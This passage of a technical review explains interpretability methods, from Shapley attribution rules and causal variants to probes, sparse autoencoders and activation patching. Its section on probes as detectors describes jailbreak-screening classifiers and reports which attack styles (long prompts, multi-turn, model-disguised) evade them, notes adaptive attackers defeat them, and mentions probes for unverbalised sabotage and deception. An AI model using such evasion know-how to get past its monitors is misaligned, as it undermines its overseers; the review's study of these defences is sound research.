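v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

The interventional rule sets the known features to their values and draws the remaining ones, R, from the data without regard to them:

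v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_R)]

(Some papers call the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold", and the interventional rule "marginal" or "off-manifold".)

The refused applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1. The score equals the savings, and its average is 3. If the savings are known, the score is 1 under either rule. If only the income is known, the conditional rule averages over applicants who earn 4, which gives a score of 2. The interventional rule sets the income to 4 and draws the savings from all applicants, which gives an average score of 3.

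| Order | Conditional rule | Interventional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | Income 2 − 3 = −1, savings 1 − 2 = −1 | Income 3 − 3 = 0, savings 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Savings, then income | Savings 1 − 3 = −2, income 1 − 1 = 0 | Savings 1 − 3 = −2, income 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Average | Income −0.5, savings −1.5 | Income 0, savings −2 |

Both pairs add up to −2, the gap between the applicant's score and the average, but they differ on whether a low income contributed to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods, and notes that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

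Readers cannot always easily tell which rule was used to compute a published SHAP value. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule in 2017, but their software approximated it by treating the features as independent, which amounts to the interventional rule. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools default to the interventional rule. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes that rule as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional rule has become standard.

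### The argument for the interventional rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP's approximation is itself the right definition. Their simplest example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary features that are always equal and take the value 1 with probability ½. When both are 1, the conditional rule gives x₂ a value of ¼, although f does not depend on x₂. The interventional rule gives it zero. The conditional result doesn't break Shapley's condition that a feature that never changes v gets zero, because the condition applies to v rather than to the network, and learning x₂ changes v by revealing x₁.

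Their general argument distinguishes a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, however the features are causally related in the world. Setting one number by hand leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, as the interventional rule assumes. The rule therefore follows from applying Pearl's do() to the network's inputs and requires no causal model of the world.

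The experiments in the paper add little to this argument. Janzing and colleagues computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear functions and compared them with what they took as the correct answer, the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its mean. The interventional values came closer, but the conditional values could not have done so, because for a linear function that product is the interventional Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

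Even if the interventional rule computes the right quantity, the impossibility theorem still applies to its Shapley values, so they may not show how the output responds to a small change in one feature.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional rules depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional rule for finding out how a particular network behaves, because its values are "true to the model". Scientists who use a network to study the world may prefer the conditional rule, because they need values that are "true to the data".

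They tested the first half of this claim on loans from the online lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the mean, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost bound to happen, because the log odds are linear in the features and the interventional value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its mean. The experiment does illustrate how people who rely on conditional values can end up changing features that don't affect the prediction.

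For the other half, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to put weight on only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. But interventional values did about as well with a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours to compute. The case for the conditional rule is therefore weaker than the first result suggests, at least for linear models.

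### Inputs the network never saw

The main objection to the interventional rule is that drawing features independently produces impossible combinations. It may pair the refused applicant's income of 4 with the savings of someone who earns ten times as much. Such combinations are harmless for the lender's simple network, but a complex network's output on them may be close to arbitrary, because it was never trained on similar ones.

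Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that interventional Shapley values can give a wrong explanation when features are correlated. They generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. The interventional values did not rank them highest for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often. The interventional procedure mixes features from different cases, which creates new outliers by breaking the correlations that define a normal case.

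In a second experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The retrained network's interventional value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

A defender of the interventional rule can argue that zero is the right value for sex if changing that entry has no effect on the output. But a zero does not show that the network treats men and women alike, since the network can reconstruct much of the same information from marital status or occupation. A nonzero conditional value also does not establish that the network uses an entry, as the −0.5 for income shows. An auditor may need to know both whether the network uses the entry for sex and whether its predictions differ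 between men and women. Comparing the predictions for the two groups is a simpler way to learn the second.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a deliberate attack that is harder to defend against. The attacker starts with a model that relies entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs, then changes its outputs on unrealistic inputs until the feature's interventional Shapley value is zero. Here the zero is misleading about the model itself. The paper proposes applying the interventional rule only in the region of the data, which prevents the attack. This restriction cannot help when two features always go together, because no realistic input separates them.

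Supporters of the conditional rule also have a reply to the example of f = x₁. If the two features are always equal, f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output in every case that can occur. The conditional rule explains both functions identically, and Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage because the rule measures the information each feature carries about the output. They illustrated this with a model that predicts whether a person has taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They retrained the model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and calculated how much each answer added to accuracy on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original model.

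Conditional values are therefore a form of association and share its usual weakness. Two networks that agree on all the existing data get the same conditional values, even if one relies on a digit's hue and the other on its shape. The dispute is mainly about whether the network's behaviour matters on inputs that break the correlations in the data, which depends on whether it will ever receive such inputs.

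The choice may matter less to people who use these explanations to make decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including conditional and interventional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. No version made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Common measures of explanation quality, such as how few features receive most of the credit, did not predict which explanations participants found clear or useful.

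### Adding a causal graph of the features

The interventional rule leaves out the effect of income on savings, and the conditional rule includes it without distinguishing it from other reasons why the two go together. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these in *Causal Shapley Values*. They also use do(), but apply it to people's actual features and not to the entries in a form:

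v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)]

In the original loan example, giving everyone an income of 4 would bring average savings to 2, so the causal values equal the conditional ones. The two differ if coming from a wealthy family raises both an applicant's income and their savings. In the earlier version of the example that includes this effect, applicants who earn 4 have average savings of 1.5, but giving everyone that income would still bring the average to 2.

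Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another way to use causal knowledge. They keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so for the loan, income must come before savings. The table gives the resulting values for income and savings, in that order.

| Method | Original example | With wealthy families |
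|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Conditional | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.75, −1.25 |
| Causal | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| Asymmetric | −1, −1 | −1.5, −0.5 |

In both versions, lowering everyone's income from the mean of 6 to 4 reduces the average score by 1. The causal Shapley value is half of that, because in half of the orders the savings are already fixed when income is added. The asymmetric value equals the full effect in the original example but overstates it when family wealth is also involved. Therefore, even a Shapley value computed from a correct causal graph is a share of the credit, which need not equal the effect of an intervention.

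Using the graph gives credit to causes that act through other features. Heskes and colleagues used a model of bicycle rentals in Washington to compare a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13°C and with similar predictions. The interventional values explained the two days in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal values also gave credit to the season, reflecting that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. In the census data, sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric value, because it comes before marital status, occupation and hours worked in the assumed order.

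However, asymmetric values can be unstable. For example, if a network computes whether two independent fair coins differ, each coin gets a value of ¼ when they do. If the user adds an arrow of strength zero from the first coin to the second in the causal graph, the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first coin and ½ for the second, while the causal values stay at ¼.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, bring a causal graph into Integrated Gradients. A separate model predicts each feature from its direct causes. The method then divides a feature's movement along the path into a part that its causes predict and a remainder:

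Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) (drᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ) (∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ) (dxᵢ/dα) dα

Here rᵢ is the remainder for feature i, sⱼ is the predicted value of feature j, and the sum runs over the features that i directly affects. For the refused applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline, income and savings both fall by 2 along the path. The fall in income predicts a fall of 1 in savings, so income gets −1 and savings get the remaining −1.

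On simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features, the method's rankings of features without causes of their own agreed almost perfectly with the true effects of interventions. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well using only 4 to 10 sampled orders, and might have matched the method with more. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse. In real immune cells exposed to interferon, the new method was better at finding the genes that regulate the response. But only 34% to 52% of its top ten genes differed in activity between exposed and unexposed cells, compared with at least 94% for Integrated Gradients. Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators often change little themselves. The comparison also favours their method, since it uses a graph that shows which genes are upstream. In simulated cells, though, it identified the right regulators for each of six transitions between cell states,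 which it could not have done from a single fixed graph alone.

### When the graph is wrong

The user has to supply the causal knowledge. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user specifies a partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, whether a hidden common cause explains the correlations within each group of features. These options do not cover every case. In the loan example with wealthy families, placing income before savings makes the software treat the whole correlation as an effect of income, which gives income a value of −0.75. Placing both in one group with a hidden common cause gives it a value of 0. The correct value is −0.5, but calculating it would require data on family wealth or an assumption about its influence.

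If the user reverses the arrow, so that savings affect income, the causal values become 0 for income and −2 for savings. The values add up to −2 with any graph, so checking the total cannot reveal the mistake.

Michiels and colleagues measured the damage from such errors in simulated gene data. They scored how well their method recovered the main regulators, on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one 100. With the correct graph, it scored 98. Reversing a quarter of the arrows among the regulators lowered this to 79, and reversing three-quarters lowered it to 51. Removing the same shares of arrows gave 93 and 70. Adding false arrows did little harm, and the score was still 94 at the highest level, probably because the model that predicts features from their causes learns to give a false cause almost no weight. A user who is unsure whether an arrow exists may therefore do better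 to include it, if its direction is not in doubt. Hidden common causes bias the sizes of the attributions even when every arrow is correct.

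## Reading information from a network's activations

Attribution methods score a network's inputs. Researchers also examine the activations between input and output to find out what information a given layer contains. Their most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations.

### What a linear probe measures

Joshi and colleagues explain linear probes with an invented example about sentiment. An experimenter runs a language model on texts labelled positive or negative and records the activations a at the twelfth layer. The probe is a logistic regression on these activations:

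p = σ(w · a + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, until p is close to 1 for positive texts and close to 0 for negative ones. In the example, the probe then classifies 92% of new texts correctly.

This accuracy measures how well a flat boundary in the space of activations separates the two groups. It could support three claims of increasing strength:

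- Sentiment can be decoded from the layer, because some classifier can extract it.
- The network represents sentiment there. The probe did not have to work it out from something else.
- The network uses sentiment, so its output depends on that information.

Joshi and colleagues hold that the 92% establishes only the first claim. They think the second needs stronger evidence, because saying that a model represents a concept implies that the concept has a causal role in the model's computation. Separating the second and third claims is still useful because researchers test them differently.

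A probe can decode income from a layer of the lender's network even if the network doesn't use income, or if the layer contains only something correlated with it. Suppose the first layer copies both income and savings from the form, and the second layer outputs the savings. A probe on the first layer recovers the applicant's income exactly, but the network doesn't use it. Now suppose the first layer copies only the savings. A probe for income will still do better than guessing, because people with higher incomes tend to have higher savings.

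### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity and training data may learn the task by itself, using little information from the network. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be a preposition throughout. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

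| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the 1,000-unit probe's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because that probe can learn nearly any labelling of words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

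Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks look nothing like natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random parameters. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret.

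Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which of a language model's internal states will lead to success. They could have scored well by detecting only a state's position in the text, since states at some positions lead to success more often than others. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

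### Comparison with a random network

Even a selective probe may find information that was already in the input. If a review contains the word "awful", a probe can detect the sentiment from a layer that only passes the words along. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing for this by running the same analysis on copies of the network with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

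To carry out the proposed test, train a probe on the real network and one on each of B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies whose probe does at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words, using 1,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. However, the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer, although the gap widened towards the later layers. As in the hypothetical 92% example, decoding a property did not show that training had put it there. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes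 straight from the words.

The test can also give a positive result. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a linear probe explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places from only the vectors that encode their names. Adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between trained and random was far larger than chance would produce. Méloux and colleagues argue that experimenters should report this difference rather than the raw accuracy.

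### Amnesic probing

Neither control tasks nor random networks show whether the network uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information from BERT's activations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. Because this is an intervention, it can support the claim that the network uses the information, which probing alone cannot.

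Suppose a linear probe for some property has the weight vector w, scaled to length 1. The experimenter replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Now w · h′ is zero for every word, so this probe can no longer tell the words apart. Other directions may still contain information about the property, so the experimenter trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise argues that removing a single direction does not test whether information is necessary.

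Deleting anything from the activations may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible to the model in this experiment, which is why the figure is so high.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
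|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

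Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the network does not use, since removing them from BERT's final activations did not harm its word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed this information in earlier layers, so the finding applies only to the step from the final activations to the predicted word. It also covers only information that linear probes can find.

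By contrast, removing the 45 part-of-speech types reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the experimenters supplied the correct tags and retrained the step that predicts the word. Removing information about phrase boundaries had a minimal effect, which Joshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute to removing part-of-speech information when they cite this study.

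Elazar and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as destructive. Supplying the correct relations brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other information too. When they repeated the experiment with the words hidden, as they are in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, which by the paper's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the relations.

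Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a property. Six properties are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that high probe accuracy does not imply that the network uses the property.

### Attention weights

Most language models are transformers, which contain attention layers. An attention layer updates each token's vector using a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens around it. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can look like an explanation of the model's output. For example, if a classifier puts a weight of 0.9 on "awful", that word may seem to be the reason it classified the text as negative.

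In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed the use of attention weights as explanations. The weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and for many inputs they found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For example, if two words have the same vector v, swapping their weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes nothing, because the weighted sum is v either way.

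Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each input, and that a trained model might never produce them. They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. When they fed both sets of weights into a simpler classifier, the new weights were less useful than the original ones, which suggests that the original weights contain information about the task. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. Both sides had to change the weights to make their case, because reading the weights alone does not show how much the output depends on them.

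### Sparse autoencoders and automatic descriptions

An experimenter who trains a probe has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without being told what they are. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that networks store many more features than they have neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rebuilding each activation vector a from a small number of them:

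z = ReLU(W a + c)

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, and zⱼ is the strength with which that feature is active. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304 activations per token at each layer.

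There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. They give the model passages in which a feature is active, and it writes a description, such as "legal terms". To score the description, they give a model passages with certain words marked, and it judges from the description alone whether the feature was active on those words. Both steps are associational. A good score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, which could be true even if the feature has no effect on the rest of the network.

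Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores at least require a trained network. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially among the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced the vector for each word with new random noise every time the word occurred.

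The descriptions of the random networks' features could still be accurate. These features tended to respond to one word or a few, and "active on this word" correctly describes such a feature. Random layers preserve enough of the text for an autoencoder to find such features. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores miss. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they did not.

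Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activation vectors, each with 100 entries and built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, which allows only a fixed number of active features, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, the fourth type found only 43%, and the others found 7% to 9%.

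On real language models, the same researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of how well single features pick out known concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. One of the restricted versions is not fully random, since it lets each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. Even so, these scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

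Méloux and colleagues argue that the problem is more general, because many different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations about equally well. The data therefore don't determine which set is right, and better statistics alone will not help. The researchers recommend restricting which explanations are allowed, reporting all those that fit, and stating how much the result varies with the random seed and the data.

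### Probes as detectors

A shop can use toothpaste sales to forecast demand for floss without knowing why the two go together. Similarly, a company that wants to catch dangerous requests to its language model needs a probe that predicts them well, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes, while running a second language model of similar size as a monitor could double the computation for each request.

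Anthropic uses probes to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system uses 40 times less computation than applying the team's earlier classifier to every exchange, and 8 times less than a two-stage system without probes. On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while the previous generation refused 0.38%. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the original version. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how accurate the probe would be alone.

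In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report error rates for individual probes they trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest averages a linear probe's scores over all the tokens in the prompt. The one they selected for further study takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a classifier.

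| Error | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

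The averaged probe fails on very long prompts, which it did not see in training, because averaging dilutes a few high scores. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −0.999. Looking for the worst passage solves this, but focusing too narrowly can cause false alarms. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also works. It reduced the share of long attacks that another type of probe missed from 88% to 1%, but training took 22 times the resources.

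Kramár and colleagues say in some places that their best probes outperform the language models and in others that the two are comparable. Their error rates support the second claim. On a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the selected probe had an error of 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

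Larger probes can use activations from more tokens and layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. Its probes range from a logistic regression on one token at one layer to a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers. Greater capacity is less of a concern here than in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, because it doesn't matter whether the network or the probe computes the answer, provided the predictions are accurate on new data.

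That condition is hard to meet when people are trying to avoid detection. A probe learns how activations correlated with attacks in its training data, and attackers have an incentive to write prompts that break that correlation. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

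## Changing a network's inputs and internal states

To learn what information a network uses, and not just what a probe can detect in it, an experimenter has to change the input or an activation, run the network again and compare the outputs.

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time, for example with a grey square in an image, and records how far the output falls. LIME covers random combinations of parts and summarises the results in a simple model:

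1. Divide the input into pieces, such as patches of an image or words of a text. Let zᵢ be 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is blank.
2. Choose many combinations of pieces at random, blank out the rest, and run the network on each altered input.
3. Give each altered input a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit the function g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ to the network's outputs by weighted least squares. The score of piece i is wᵢ.

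Suppose a dog detector outputs 1 if at least one of two patches contains a dog, and a bicycle detector outputs 1 only if both patches contain a wheel. The dog detector receives an image in which both patches contain a dog, and the bicycle detector receives one in which both contain a wheel. The two patches of an image always get equal scores, which are as follows.

| Method | Each dog | Each wheel |
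|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME, weight halved for each blank patch | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Occlusion gives each dog a score of zero because covering one leaves the other in view. With equal weights, LIME scores a patch by averaging its effect with the other patch present and with it absent, so the two detectors get the same scores. Changing the weights changes the scores, even though the network and the image stay the same. Users therefore need to know how the software sets the weights before relying heavily on the size of a LIME score.

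Both methods also run the network on inputs with blank patches, which may never have appeared in its training data. The output can then change because of the patch itself rather than because of what it hides. Interventional Shapley values have the same problem when they combine features that never occur together.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can make similar changes inside the network. In a transformer, each token has a vector to which every layer adds its output, and all later layers take this running total as input. Researchers usually alter whole layers, single neurons, or attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

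Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for most activations. The mean can be just as unnatural. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their mean, the circle's centre, never occurs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that could really occur, and that experimenters should instead use the component's activation on another input.

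Using another input also makes the experiment more specific. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry information about the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the kind of fact wanted. Ablation disturbs all of this at once. Activation patching can disturb just one part of it, as in this procedure from Heimersheim and Nanda:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
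2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest, or use gradients to approximate the results more cheaply.

Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the components that encode the prompt's language. Patching misses components that respond the same way to both prompts. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's cannot reveal what makes the model answer with a country. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small differences between prompts when exploring, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a hypothesis.

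### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020. Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In a toy network with input x, one component A that equals x, and output y = 2A + x, changing x from 0 to 1 raises y by 3, which is the total effect. The indirect effect is 2, the increase in y when x stays at 0 but A is set to 1, the value it would have if x were 1. The direct effect is 1, the increase in y when x changes to 1 but A is held at 0.

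The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the output is linear. If the output were A × x, the total effect would be 1, but the direct and indirect effects would both be 0, because changing only A or only x would leave the output at 0.

Whether the result of patching is called an indirect effect or a total effect depends on what counts as the cause. Mueller describes patching an activation from "The managers" into a run on "The manager" and measuring how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". The cause here is the change of prompt, so the shift is the indirect effect through the patched component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the component itself as the cause and call the same kind of shift its total effect. The component's direct effect is the change in output when all later components are held at their original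 activations.

Path patching isolates individual routes through a network by changing what one component passes to one other component. It can distinguish two cases for which ordinary patching gives the same results. In the first, a component affects the output only through a later component. In the second, it affects the output directly, and the later component amplifies or cancels its signal.

### Necessary and sufficient components

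Suppose components A and B feed into a third, C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run, where the model behaves as usual, and both 0 in the corrupted run, where an altered prompt removes the behaviour. The experimenter can corrupt A in the clean run or restore it in the corrupted run.

| Experiment | Output if C = A OR B | Output if C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
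| Clean run, A corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. They illustrate this with logic gates. Each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, so corrupting components one at a time misses both inputs. Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, so restoring components one at a time misses both.

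Sufficiency in this sense can be misleading. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the clean state of everything before it. The head is still part of the mechanism, and corrupting it stops the model from producing "Prize".

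These differences matter when researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, note that most search methods only corrupt components. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output needs just one input to each OR gate, so a search for small circuits discards the others. They propose also searching by restoring components. A connection found only by corrupting components belongs to an AND gate, and one found only by restoring them belongs to an OR gate. If a connection appears in both searches, the components' contributions add up. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some additive connections will look like gates.

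The OR gate is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. Mueller argues that one-at-a-time interventions on neural networks miss redundant causes in the same way. Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network, so the suggested compromises are to search for sets of components step by step, and to force a component on where it is normally inactive as well as ablating it where it is active. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually each add something measurable, so single ablations can still detect them.

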